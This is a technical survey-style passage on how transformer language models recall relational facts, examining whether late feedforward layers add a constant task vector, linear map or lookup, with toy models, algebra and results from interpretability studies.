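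Recall doesn't depend on feedforward layers to the same degree in all models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) corrupted the name of the subject, such as the country, then restored one component's output at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Early feedforward layers had large effects in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention layers had larger effects in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen. However, cutting off those attention layers in a second test hardly reduced the recovery. Choe and colleagues argue that this test failed to suppress attention properly, and a third test, in which they set outputs to zero, again indicated that attention mattered more. The disagreement between the tests makes the Qwen result less certain. All three tests also concern the position of the subject, whereas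 the switch from "Poland" to "Warsaw" happens at the end of the prompt.

There is also evidence against the claim that copying works without feedforward layers. *More Than Memory* (2026) varies the strength of one layer's feedforward output while a model retrieves information from a long text. It reports that skipping the output helps at some layers and hurts at others, and that a layer's role can change with the kind of retrieval. If so, removing many feedforward layers at once could leave accuracy almost unchanged because the gains and losses cancel out.

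Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* that attention can control whether feedforward layers recall a fact at all. They gave models that read both text and images a false statement about a person, building or artwork, then asked about that subject by name or by picture. Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised country for only 2% of named buildings but 83% of pictured ones. Removing early feedforward layers at the position of the picture made the memorised answer much less likely, but removing them at the position of a written name made little difference.

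The team then blocked the written name from attending to the false statement, and the memorised answer became much more likely. Most of that gain disappeared when they restored the feedforward outputs from the ordinary run, so attention to the false statement had been suppressing recall in the feedforward layers. For pictures, the model recognised the subject too late for this to happen. A similar interaction could explain part of the 2023 result, since removing feedforward layers would do little harm in a copying task if attention had already suppressed their recall. Paraselli and colleagues studied early layers at the subject's position, so this explanation still needs to be tested in the late layers at the end of the prompt.

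## Whether the update is a constant vector, a linear map or a lookup

In the ablation experiments, removing the top third of GPT2-Medium's feedforward layers impaired uppercasing, and adding one saved vector in their place restored most of it. A constant vector can therefore replace much of what these layers contribute to that task, but the layers may still output a different vector for each word. Merullo and colleagues call the update "content-independent", which is a claim about the layer's own output. At least three other descriptions fit much of the same evidence.

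### Four kinds of operation

In the table, $x$ is the stream at the last position just before the feedforward output is added.

| Hypothesis | Stream after the layer | Layer's output | Numbers that specify it in GPT2-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | $x + o$ | The same vector for every country | 1,024 |
| Linear map | $Wx$ | Proportional to the stream | 1,048,576 |
| Affine map | $Wx + b$ | A fixed part and a part that varies with the stream | 1,049,600 |
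| Lookup | $x + o_{\text{country}}$ | A separate vector for each country | 1,024 per country |

A translation is an affine map $Ax + b$ in which $A$ is the identity, and a linear map is one in which $b$ is zero. A lookup can imitate all three on the countries used in the fit, because it can store any output for each country. We therefore need to test the hypotheses on other countries. If the layer performs a translation, it has the same output for Poland and China, whereas if it performs a lookup, its output for Poland gives no information about its output for China.

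Testing on held-out countries matters just as much for the maps that use a matrix. The capitals task has only 248 places, while the stream has 1,024 dimensions. Unless some of the 248 streams are linear combinations of others, some matrix will turn them into any 248 outputs, even random ones. A perfect fit to the countries used to fit the matrix is therefore not evidence that the layer applies such a map.

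Because of its function $f$, the feedforward layer as a whole is neither linear nor affine, but it can behave like an affine map on a narrow set of inputs. Suppose that $f$ sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, which is roughly what GPT-2's smooth curve does. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each silent one. For all normalised inputs $x$ that activate the same neurons,

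$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2 D W_1\, x + (W_2 D\, b_1 + b_2)$$

which is an affine map. If these neurons are also about equally active for every country, the output is nearly constant. The claim of a constant update is therefore about the layer's output on prompts that ask for a capital, and the same layer may do something quite different on other text.

A direct test would be to save the output of layer 19 for every country, replace each output with the average of all the others, and count how many capitals the model still gets right. If it gets nearly all of them right, a constant vector is enough. If it misses many but an affine map fitted to other countries recovers them, the part of the output that varies by country also matters. No one appears to have published this test for GPT2-Medium. The transplant is a partial test, showing that a vector from one country can work for others.

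### When one vector works for every country

Adding a vector $o$ puts the answer (the capital) ahead of the argument (the country) only if $o \cdot (u_{\text{answer}} - u_{\text{argument}})$ exceeds the argument's lead before the addition. That lead is positive whenever the country ranks first, so a single $o$ can work for every country only if it has a positive inner product with every difference $u_{\text{answer}} - u_{\text{argument}}$. This means each difference must form an angle of less than 90 degrees with $o$, so the differences must share a direction at least in this weak sense.

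In a space of 1,024 dimensions, it isn't surprising that one vector can raise every capital relative to its country. If the 248 differences are linearly independent, we can choose a vector $o$ to have any inner products with them, even if the steps from countries to capitals have nothing in common. The fact that a vector saved from one country works for others is more informative, because if the differences pointed in unrelated directions, a vector that moved the stream from Poland towards Warsaw would be as likely to lower "Beijing" relative to "China" as to raise it.

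The answer also has to beat the other capitals. Suppose the same $o$ produces "Warsaw" for Poland and "Beijing" for China. Then

$$(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Beijing}}) \cdot (x_{\text{Poland}} + o) > 0$$

$$(u_{\text{Beijing}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}}) \cdot (x_{\text{China}} + o) > 0$$

When we add the two inequalities, $o$ cancels:

$$(u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{Beijing}}) \cdot (x_{\text{Poland}} - x_{\text{China}}) > 0$$

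Leaving aside normalisation and later layers, adding the same vector for every country at layer 19 can produce the right capitals for both Poland and China only if Warsaw's score minus Beijing's is already higher on the Poland prompt than on the China prompt. Early decoding at layer 18 gives the four scores needed to check this. If the condition failed for many pairs of countries that the model answers correctly, a constant vector at layer 19 couldn't explain the answers.

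### A toy model with three dimensions

Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0, −1) for Poland, (1, 0, 1) for Warsaw, (0, 1, −1) for China and (0, 1, 1) for Beijing. The first two entries identify the country, and the third separates capitals from countries. The stream is (3, 0, −1) on a prompt about Poland and (0, 3, −1) on one about China. The layer adds $o$ = (0, 0, 3) to both.

| Token | Poland prompt | After adding $o$ | China prompt | After adding $o$ | $o$ decoded alone |
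|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Warsaw | 2 | 5 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| China | 1 | −2 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Beijing | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The added vector turns Poland into Warsaw and China into Beijing. When decoded alone, it gives the two capitals equally high scores, so it represents "a capital" rather than a particular one. On the Poland prompt, Warsaw scores 3 points higher than Beijing both before and after the addition.

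A lookup can pass the same transplant test. Suppose the layer adds (2, 0, 2) for Poland, twice Warsaw's unembedding vector. Transplanted into the China prompt, this gives (2, 3, 1), and Beijing still scores 4 to Warsaw's 3 because the stream already contains a large China component. With two copies, Warsaw scores 7 to Beijing's 6, and with six copies it scores 23 to 14. Merullo's team used six copies, and "Beijing" still ranked first. The six copies make the experiment a harder test of the constant-vector claim than it first appears, because they would also have multiplied any strong preference for Warsaw.

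A linear map can fit these numbers too. If the layer adds $-3$ times the stream's third entry to that entry, its output is (0, 0, 3) for both prompts, because both have −1 there. The translation gives the same output. The two hypotheses differ only when the third entry has another value. For a stream of (3, 0, 1), where Warsaw already leads, the translation would increase its lead, but the linear map would change the answer back to Poland. In GPT2-Medium, when the prompt contains the answer, "Warsaw" ranks first before layer 19 and stays first. That counts against this particular linear map, although the layer may behave differently on a copying prompt.

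### Linear relational embeddings

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an affine map can replace a much longer stretch of computation. The map's input $s$ is the stream at the argument's last token in an early or middle layer. Its output is the final stream at the end of the prompt, from which the model decodes its answer. The paper treats all the attention and feedforward layers in between as one function $F$.

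The team derived the matrix from the model instead of fitting it to pairs of countries and capitals. For each of eight examples, they computed the Jacobian $J_i$, a matrix that describes how a small change in $s_i$ changes $F(s_i)$. This gives a straight-line approximation to $F$ near that example. They averaged the eight approximations:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big), \qquad F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

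The factor $\beta$ corrects for slopes that are too small. The result is called a linear relational embedding, though it is affine. The embedding is faithful for a new input if its top token matches the model's.

The team examined 47 relations in GPT-J. For 48% of them, the maps were faithful for more than half of the arguments. The second column below shows how often the map's answer matched the model's. The third shows how often editing $s$ with the inverted map made the model give a different answer that the researchers had chosen.

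| Relation | Matching answers | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 92–93% | 96–97% |
| Capital of a country | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| Sport of an athlete | 78–81% | 90% |
| Occupation of a person | 41–46% | 55–58% |
| Chief executive of a company | Under 6% | – |

The ranges cover different phrasings of the prompt. GPT-J could name the chief executives of dozens of companies, so the affine map failed on facts the model had learned. Capitals are among the relations for which the map works well, but the data set has only 24 countries. Setting aside the eight examples leaves 16, so each country accounts for about six percentage points.

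The need for the factor $\beta$ also shows that $F$ is not strictly affine. An affine function has the same slope everywhere, but for capitals, the true change in $F$ from one country to another was about 4.2 times what the average slope predicted, so $F$ must be much steeper between the countries than at the countries themselves. The affine map often identifies the right top token, but it doesn't describe $F$ accurately. With $\beta = 1$, it matched 43% of the model's answers on average over all relations. With $\beta = 2.25$, the value the team chose for GPT-J, it matched 59%. With $\beta = 0$, where every argument gets the same answer, it still matched 17%, presumably because some relations have very few possible answers.

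### Does the need for a matrix refute the constant vector?

Inspired by Merullo's result, Hernandez's team included a translation baseline, which adds the same vector, the average difference between the final stream and $s$, to every $s$. It did clearly worse than the affine map, and the team concluded that both the matrix and the constant are necessary.

Their conclusion is about the whole path from the word "Poland" to the answer, so it is compatible with the other paper's constant update in one layer. As a simplified example, suppose an attention head multiplies the stream $s$ at "Poland" by a fixed matrix $A$ and writes $As$ at the last position. If a feedforward layer there adds a constant $o$, the result is $As + o$. The full path is then affine in $s$, even though the feedforward layer only adds a constant.

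The baseline is also weaker than it could be. If $\bar{s}$ is the average of the eight inputs and $\bar{F}$ is the average of the eight final streams, the translation gives

$$s + (\bar{F} - \bar{s}) = \bar{F} + (s - \bar{s})$$

Only $s - \bar{s}$ differs from one country to another. The affine map has a factor that enlarges its country-specific part, but the translation does not. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that without such a factor, even the affine map returns much the same answer for every argument, because the constant $\bar{F}$ dominates. Giving the translation an adjustable factor, as in $\bar{F} + \gamma(s - \bar{s})$, would make the comparison fairer.

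Xia and Kalita (2025) separated the parts more systematically in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, testing the matrix alone, the constant alone and both together on an existing collection of word analogies. In GPT-J, the matrix alone reproduced 90% of the model's answers on 14 relations between word forms, and adding the constant raised this to 95%. On the other relations, including encyclopedic ones, the matrix alone reproduced 40%, and adding the constant raised this to 61%. No purely additive method could reproduce the changes in word form.

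Addition mattered much more for the typical colours of things. In Llama-7B, the matrix alone scored 19% on this relation, the constant alone 45%, and the two together 70%. "Additive" and "multiplicative" therefore describe particular relations better than they describe language models in general. Xia and Kalita averaged the best result over several layers, so the exact percentages may be too high, but the contrast between relations is large. This contrast loosely fits the transplant results, where the past-tense vector made the answer the top prediction less often than the capitals vector did. However, the uppercasing vector, which also changes a word's form, worked best of all, so a simple division between word forms and facts doesn't fit all the results.

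The arithmetic may also hold in only part of the stream, as the gain that Feucht and colleagues got from their attention-head matrix suggests. If $L$ is that matrix, their result has the form

$$L x_{\text{answer}} \approx L x_{\text{argument}} + c$$

This is a translation within the part of the stream that $L$ preserves. The rest of the stream can differ between countries without affecting the translation.

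### Where the fact is stored

If layer 19 adds only "a capital", the pairing of Poland with Warsaw must come from somewhere else. In the toy model, it comes from the unembedding vectors, where Poland and Warsaw have the same first entry. In a real model, earlier layers could also write information about Warsaw into the stream at the word "Poland", and attention could carry it to the end of the prompt.

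Hernandez and colleagues provide good evidence for this second route. Their maps did poorly on the argument's raw embedding, before any layer had processed it. They also tried to make GPT-J give wrong answers, for instance by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo. On 11,891 such prompts about various relations, the model gave the true answer only 2% of the time, while the affine map, applied to the stream at the argument's last mention, gave it 54% of the time. So the fact was often still present at "England" when the model was about to answer "Oslo".

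Rohweder and colleagues left the relation out of the measurement. They estimated an average Jacobian for countries in OLMo-3-7B, a recent open model, using the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with no prompts about capitals and no pairs of countries and capitals. The capital still appeared among the readout's top five tokens for 42% of 24 countries. The capital thus seems to be available in the stream at a country's name before a prompt asks for it.

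They then used this readout to predict which relations would have faithful affine maps. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.74. The affine maps matched the model's answer for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. The researchers conclude that success depends largely on what the argument's stream already contains, and less on the relation. One exception is the map from first names to genders, which works well because there are only two possible answers, even though people aren't known for their gender. The researchers chose each map's layer and scaling factor using the same items they scored, so the percentages are somewhat optimistic.

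In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in small models they trained from scratch. The facts were random pairings of 4,096 subjects with 4,096 attributes, for up to 16 relations. They proved that a one-layer transformer can store such facts in embeddings whose dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. Each subject's embedding is then a sum of the vectors for all its attributes, and a small feedforward network selects the one that answers the question.

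To find out whether trained models work this way, the team froze a trained model and replaced all the facts with new random ones, rewriting only the subjects' embeddings to encode the new attributes. The frozen feedforward layer then gave many of the new answers correctly. It had not been trained on the new facts, so it can't have stored them and must have learned a general way to select an attribute.

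This complicates the choice between a constant vector and a lookup. The selecting layer's output differs for each subject, as it would in a lookup, but the layer stores none of the facts. Finding that layer 19's outputs vary across countries therefore wouldn't by itself show that the layer holds a list of capitals. Showing that would also require changing the information about a country in the residual stream and checking whether the output changes to match.

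When Ravfogel's models were too small to store everything, 78–84% of their errors gave another attribute of the right subject. The transplant experiment produced the opposite kind of error when it gave Vienna for Armenia, which is the right relation but the wrong country.

The experiments with frozen layers cover only the small models. For pretrained models, Ravfogel's team trained affine maps from the subject's stream to the answer's unembedding vector. On a standard collection of facts, the maps ranked the right token first 53–55% of the time in three models, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. They worked best on the stream about three-quarters of the way through the network. The information is therefore available in a simple form, but the models may not retrieve it with an affine map.

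### What later studies mean by linear

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, use a stricter definition of linearity, which concerns probabilities as well as the top answer. They take a sentence $s$, a question $q$ and a short list of allowed answers. The relation is linear if each answer $y$ has a fixed vector $w_y$ and a fixed number $b_y$ such that

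$$p(y \mid s, q) = \frac{e^{w_y \cdot x(s) + b_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{w_{y'} \cdot x(s) + b_{y'}}}$$

where $x(s)$ is the stream for the sentence without the question. They train the vectors and numbers to bring the two sides as close together as possible.

The team tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on questions about a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truth. For tense, the predicted probabilities were very close to the model's own in Llama (KL divergence of about 0.02) and less close in Gemma (0.23). For language, the F1 score for agreement between predicted and actual top answers, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma. So the same relation can be nearly linear in one model and much less so in another.

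Hernandez's Jacobian method found a good approximation only for the question about truth, although the trained maps did well on several of the others. The method's failure on a relation therefore doesn't prove that the relation is nonlinear, which also weakens the evidence from the chief-executive relation. But the trained maps learned from thousands of sentences and chose from at most 20 answers. Picking "Beijing" from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens is much harder, and none of the four questions concerns capitals or any other fact about a named entity.

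### A proof that training can produce the arithmetic

*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* proves that gradient descent, the usual training method, can train a one-layer transformer to add a task vector, under certain assumptions about the data.

Each relation $k$ has a vector $a_k$ for the relation itself and a vector $b_k$ that distinguishes two arguments. All these vectors are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Leaving out noise and a word's other meanings, an argument and its answer are

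$$x = 0.1\,a_k \pm b_k, \qquad y = a_k \pm b_k$$

with the same sign in both. The difference $y - x$ is always $0.9\,a_k$, so the data already contain the rule "answer ≈ argument + task vector". The toy model of Poland and China has a similar structure, with the third entry in the role of $a_k$.

According to the theorem, a network trained on single questions with answers learns to produce almost exactly $a_k$, which gives the right answer when added to any argument of that relation. If the network is trained on lists of arguments and answers instead, its output also contains parts of the $b_k$ vectors, which interfere with the addition. In a simulation with two relations, the first network's test error fell to zero within 2,000 rounds of training, while the second's was still about 0.2 after 5,000.

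Some empirical evidence supports the assumption about the data. When the researchers projected GPT2-Medium's vectors at layer 22 into two and three dimensions, countries, capitals and the saved vector roughly followed the rule. But they acknowledge that the saved vector doesn't exactly match the model's representation of "capital", and that the theory covers only single-token answers.

The proof is least informative about the feedforward layer. What the paper calls an MLP is a single matrix inside the attention step, followed by a normalisation. It has no nonlinear neurons between two matrices, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether training would make a layer like GPT2-Medium's layer 19 output a constant, select an attribute or store a list of capitals.

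## Which relations a constant update can serve

In the three tasks of the original paper, each argument has one answer, and two arguments rarely share an answer. Poland maps to Warsaw, "brown" to "Brown", and "abolish" to "abolished". In many other relations, two arguments can share an answer, as Mexico and Spain share an official language, or be each other's answers, as "hot" and "cold" are opposites. Simple algebra shows why adding the same vector $o$ for every argument might not work for these relations.

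### What exact addition rules out

Suppose that adding $o$ to the vector for an argument gave exactly the vector for its answer. Then

$$x_{\text{Mexico}} + o = y_{\text{Spanish}} = x_{\text{Spain}} + o$$

so $x_{\text{Mexico}} = x_{\text{Spain}}$, and the model couldn't tell the two countries apart. For opposites,

$$x_{\text{hot}} + o = x_{\text{cold}}, \qquad x_{\text{cold}} + o = x_{\text{hot}}$$

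Suppose adding a vector $o$ turns each word into its opposite, so that $\text{hot} + o = \text{cold}$ and $\text{cold} + o = \text{hot}$. Adding the two equations gives $2o = 0$, so $o$ is zero and "hot" and "cold" have the same vector. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* gives this proof. *RotatE* (2019) makes the same point about TransE, an older method that stores facts as vectors and trains them so that the argument plus the relation equals the answer.

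Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function On Then Performance*, objected that such proofs assume exact equality. A model can instead be trained so that a fact counts as true whenever the distance $\|x + o - y\|$ is at most a tolerance $\gamma$. Mexico and Spain can then share a language as long as their vectors are no more than $2\gamma$ apart.

Opposites also become possible, but at a price. Let $d = x_{\text{hot}} - x_{\text{cold}}$. Both directions of the relation hold if $\|d + o\| \le \gamma$ and $\|d - o\| \le \gamma$. Squaring the two conditions and averaging them gives

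$$\|d\|^2 + \|o\|^2 \le \gamma^2$$

so $o$ must be shorter than $\gamma$. But the length of $o$ is also the distance for the false claim that "hot" is the opposite of "hot", so the method would accept that claim too. Nayyeri's team avoids this in its proof for opposites by requiring the distance to equal $\gamma$ exactly.

### A language model only needs the right top token

A language model answers "Spanish" whenever that token has the highest score, no matter how far the residual stream is from any particular vector. So different countries can share an answer even though the stream remains different for each.

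For example, let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0, 0, −1) for Mexico, (0, 1, 0, −1) for Spain, (0, 0, 1, −1) for Poland, (1, 1, 0, 1) for Spanish and (0, 0, 1, 1) for Polish. The stream is (3, 0, 0, −1) on a prompt about Mexico, (0, 3, 0, −1) for Spain and (0, 0, 3, −1) for Poland. In each case, the country scores 4 and its language scores 2. Adding $o$ = (0, 0, 0, 3) raises the right language's score to 5, and no other token scores more than 2. The same vector works for all three countries, as long as the unembedding vector for "Spanish" overlaps with the stream for both Mexico and Spain.

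Adding a constant vector $o$ fails for opposites. On every prompt, it changes the score of "cold" minus the score of "hot" by the same amount, $(u_{\text{cold}} - u_{\text{hot}}) \cdot o$. If the prompt asks for the opposite of "hot" and "hot" has the higher score, this amount must be positive to make "cold" score higher. If the prompt asks for the opposite of "cold" and "cold" has the higher score, the amount must be negative. So if the word in the prompt starts with the higher score in both cases, no constant vector can produce both answers, leaving aside normalisation and later layers.

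Later layers can get around this. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports a single vector that makes GPT-J produce opposites. After a phrase such as "When I think of the word x, it usually means", the model gave the opposite of x in 0.3% of cases without the vector and 67.7% with it. The test included only words whose opposites GPT-J could name after ten examples. The researchers added the vector at layer 9 of 28. Such vectors have almost no effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation in the layers that follow. The update vectors from GPT2-Medium, by contrast, work when added late and resemble word2vec offsets more closely.

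### Six more relations in GPT2-Medium

Merullo and colleagues also read GPT2-Medium's predictions layer by layer for six other relations. All six appear in a test set for static word vectors, such as word2vec's. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built this set in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* to find out where the word2vec offset method works. It covers 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The last column below shows their results for 1,000-dimensional vectors, which they computed from how often words occur within three words of each other.

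| Relation | Example | Do arguments share answers? | GPT2-Medium | Offset method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym (broader category) | plum, fruit | Often | 30.4% | 4–10% |
| Nationality | Lincoln, American | Often | 73.2% | 10% |
| Official language | Bolivia, Spanish | Often | 71.2% | 28% |
| Adjective with "un-" | able, unable | No | 12.0% | 13% |
| Third-person verb | follow, follows | No | 22.4% | 37% |
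| Plural noun | student, students | Rarely | 51.6% | 71% |

In the first three relations, the argument didn't rise before the answer. This fits the exact algebra, since these are the relations in which different arguments often share an answer. But the pattern was also mostly absent for plurals, although nearly every noun has its own plural, so a one-to-one relation isn't enough to produce it. The algebra doesn't fully explain the first three results either, because adding a constant vector can give several countries the same language.

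GPT2-Medium was most accurate on nationality and official language, so a model can answer well without the argument appearing first. The pattern that Merullo's team found for capitals is therefore one way of answering, and we can't tell from a model's accuracy whether it uses that pattern.

The absence of the pattern doesn't show that the update varies between arguments. The layer-by-layer readings show only whether "Bolivia" becomes a likely next word at the end of the prompt. A feedforward layer could still add a constant "a language" vector to a stream that represents Bolivia in a form the output step doesn't decode. Attention could also bring "Spanish" directly to the last position, so that a late feedforward layer has nothing to convert. To distinguish these cases, one could save the update vector from a question about Bolivia's language and insert it into a meaningless prompt that ends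 by predicting "Poland". If this raises "Polish" in the predictions more than a vector from an unrelated task does, the saved vector carries something like "language of".

If the tokenizer splits some of the "un-" adjectives after "un", those answers share the first token, "un", which is the only token that early decoding tracks. The relation is then not one-to-one at the level of tokens.

### What the offset method can and can't predict

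The first column of percentages shows how often the model answers a prompt correctly, and the second shows how often adding an offset to a static word vector gives the right word. Although these are different measures, they show that the offset method's accuracy on static vectors is a poor guide to what a transformer can answer. For nationality, the offset method was right 10% of the time and GPT2-Medium 73.2%, but for plurals the offset method did better.

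Capitals, the main example in the original paper, are an unusually favourable case, so judging vector arithmetic by them alone overestimates how well it works. The offset method got 77% of them right, the highest score of all 40 relations for these vectors. GloVe, a widely used set of static vectors, averaged 28.5% across the 40 relations, although it scored 80.4% on the 2013 test set. Gladkova and colleagues point out that two categories about capitals make up more than half of the questions about meaning in the 2013 set.

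The rule that excludes the question's words from the possible answers can also inflate the offset method's scores. Contessi, Fosci and Psaila illustrate this in *Linguistic Analogies in Word Embeddings* with a sketch of trains − train + dog. The word nearest the result is "dog", but the program discards it and returns the next nearest, "dogs". They cite earlier work in which accuracy fell almost to zero without this rule.

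This may explain part of the contrast for plurals. A plural can score well because it is the nearest neighbour of its singular, even if the offset contributes little. The errors that Gladkova's team describes are consistent with this. When they used the pair "cherry" and "red" to find the colour of a potato, the method tended to return "potatoes". The exclusion rule doesn't apply inside a transformer, so it can't raise GPT2-Medium's score.

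The rule may also explain an odd result for opposites. Pairs such as "up" and "down" reached 33%, more than any other relation between word meanings outside the encyclopedic group, although zero is the only offset that satisfies the algebra exactly. With that offset, the method returns the nearest neighbour of "up" once "up" itself is excluded, which could well be "down".

### Meaning and spelling in Llama-2-7b

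A relation may fail the offset test because the vectors also contain information unrelated to it. The vector for "dance" has to represent the word's meaning, spelling and grammar, but how its meaning differs from that of "code" is irrelevant to forming "dancing". For this reason, Feucht and colleagues multiplied each vector from Llama-2-7b by a matrix that keeps one kind of information before doing the arithmetic.

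They built the matrix from attention heads that an earlier study had identified. Some of these heads copy the meaning of an earlier word in the text, while others copy its exact tokens. The fixed matrix that determines what a head writes is a product of two smaller ones, $OV$. Feucht's team added up these products for a set $C$ of 80 heads that copy meaning:

$$L = \sum_{h \in C} O_h V_h$$

They built a second matrix in the same way from 80 heads that copy tokens. To test an analogy, they computed

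$$L x_{\text{Athens}} - L x_{\text{Greece}} + L x_{\text{China}}$$

and checked whether the nearest of the transformed vectors, among all words in the task, was $L x_{\text{Beijing}}$. With the meaning matrix, accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. The researchers then kept only the 256 strongest of the matrix's 4,096 directions, and accuracy didn't suffer. So a small part of the stream is enough for this arithmetic.

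This test is easier than the 2013 one in that the candidates are only the words in the task, but harder in that they include the words in the question. The researchers note that wrong answers to some grammatical questions were often one of the question's own words.

The best matrix depended on the relation. The meaning matrix worked best for capitals and for family words such as "uncle" and "aunt". The token matrix did well when the spelling changed, as in "quick" and "quickly", and raised accuracy for pairs like "code" and "coding" from around 30% to around 80%. Both worked for plural nouns. For third-person verbs such as "searches", only the token matrix worked, perhaps because the ending marks agreement with the subject and adds nothing to the meaning. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither matrix beat the sum over all attention heads, so the split into meaning and spelling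 doesn't explain every relation.

Feucht's team attributes some failures to the same algebra as above. In tasks such as naming a word's first letter, many words share an answer. For adjectives and their negatives, the team argues that one offset can't equal both possible − impossible and impossible − possible. But this argument applies only to relations that run both ways. "Add un-" runs only from "likely" to "unlikely", and a fixed vector could in principle represent that. The difficulty of "un-" adjectives, which also shows up in GPT2-Medium and in static vectors, therefore needs another explanation.

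On their project page, Feucht and colleagues explain why they suspect that their offset for capitals is the update vector from GPT2-Medium. The update happens in the later layers, after the heads that copy meaning have written to the stream. They conjecture that late feedforward layers have learned to operate in the part of the stream where these heads write, because relations between words have a simple form there. If they are right, a constant update can work for a relation whose offset is nearly constant in that part, even if it is far from constant in the stream as a whole.

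The conjecture fits capitals better than it fits uppercasing. Uppercasing is a matter of spelling, yet it gave the most successful transplants. To cover both, feedforward layers would also have to work where the token-copying heads write. The two results also come from different models. One could test the conjecture in GPT2-Medium by finding its meaning-copying heads and checking whether $L o_{19}$ points in the same direction as $L(x_{\text{Warsaw}} - x_{\text{Poland}})$.

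### Two-step questions

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied when a model skips a step in a two-step task. They wrote 18 tasks that combine two relations, such as finding a film's director and then the director's year of birth. The prompt for this task gives ten examples of films and years but never mentions directors. They tested Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters and kept only the questions for which it got each step and the whole task right. They then used early decoding to see whether the intermediate answer appeared at any layer.

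In some tasks, the intermediate answer became readable before the final answer. For example, when the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite became readable first. In the task about films, the director never became readable. Most individual questions were also clear cases. For 82% of all questions, the intermediate answer's highest reciprocal rank was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5.

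Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that a model goes straight to the answer if a single translation already leads there. For each task, they took the input embedding $x_i$ of each argument, averaged over its tokens, and the unembedding vector $y_i$ of the answer's first token. On 100 examples they fitted the vector $o$ that minimises the squared error. For a translation, this is simply the average difference:

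$$o = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} (y_i - x_i)$$

The cosine between $x + o$ and $y$ measures the fit on the remaining examples. This translation spans the entire network, from the first vector to the output step, whereas the update in GPT2-Medium comes from one late layer.

The better the translation fitted a task, the less visible the intermediate answer was. Differences in fit accounted for 65% of the variation in visibility between tasks ($r^2 = 0.65$). Accuracy was only weakly related to either measure. In four other models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, the same analysis gave $r^2$ values between 0.61 and 0.75. The relationship was weaker when the researchers read the stream with a different decoder ($r^2 = 0.30$), and when they fitted linear maps instead of translations (0.53 on average over the five models).

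The algebra suggests why opposites in Spanish would be a poor fit. Suppose that one vector leads exactly from each English word to its Spanish equivalent, and another from each English word to the Spanish for its opposite. With "bogus" and "authentic" as the pair, the first condition gives

$$y_{\text{auténtico}} - y_{\text{falso}} = x_{\text{authentic}} - x_{\text{bogus}}$$

and the second gives the same left-hand side equal to $x_{\text{bogus}} - x_{\text{authentic}}$. Both can hold only if the two English words have the same vector. A model that translates words in roughly this way therefore has to find the opposite by some other means.

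The high cosine on the film task may mean that the answers are alike, not that a translation leads from a particular film to a particular year. As in the translation baseline of Hernandez's team, the prediction is the average answer $\bar{y}$ plus the argument's deviation from the average argument. When the answers are alike, $\bar{y}$ alone is already close to each of them. Years of birth resemble one another, especially since Llama 3 splits "1942" into "194" and "2" and the fit uses only the first token. Subtracting the cosine that $\bar{y}$ achieves on its own would separate the two explanations.

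### What a correlation over tasks can show

The value of 0.65 was calculated from 12 tasks, because six of the 18 had fewer than ten usable questions. The 12 tasks aren't independent, since they fall into five groups: opposites in three languages, two tasks about years of birth, two about capitals, two about companies and three that double a number. Even if they were independent, a 95% confidence interval for $r^2$ would run from about 0.2 to 0.9. Repeating the analysis on other models shows that the result isn't limited to one network, but it adds no new tasks.

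Tasks with a good translation tend to lack a visible intermediate answer, but this correlation doesn't show that the translation causes the model to skip the step, or that the model adds this vector at all. Something else could produce both. For example, if a landmark and a capital often occur together in the training text, training might align their vectors and also teach the model to go directly from the landmark to the capital.

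Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether the model can use the intermediate answers. They copied a stream vector from a prompt asking for the German translation of one word's opposite into a prompt asking for the Spanish translation of another word's opposite. The original answer became much less likely and the Spanish for the first word's opposite became more likely, so the copied vector carried that opposite in a form the model could use. The effect was smaller in tasks about products and companies. Within those tasks, it was larger on questions where the intermediate answer was readable. This supports treating a readable intermediate answer as a sign of an intermediate step, but it doesn't explain why the model takes that step in only some tasks.

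### How often the pair occurs in training

The training text may affect which relations a constant update can serve. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines how the frequency of facts affects the affine maps that Hernandez's team introduced. The study covers GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, all with public training data. For OLMo, the team searched about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms and counted how often each argument and its answer occurred in the same training sequence. They judged each map by the share of successful edits to the model's answer, one of the two measures in Hernandez's study.

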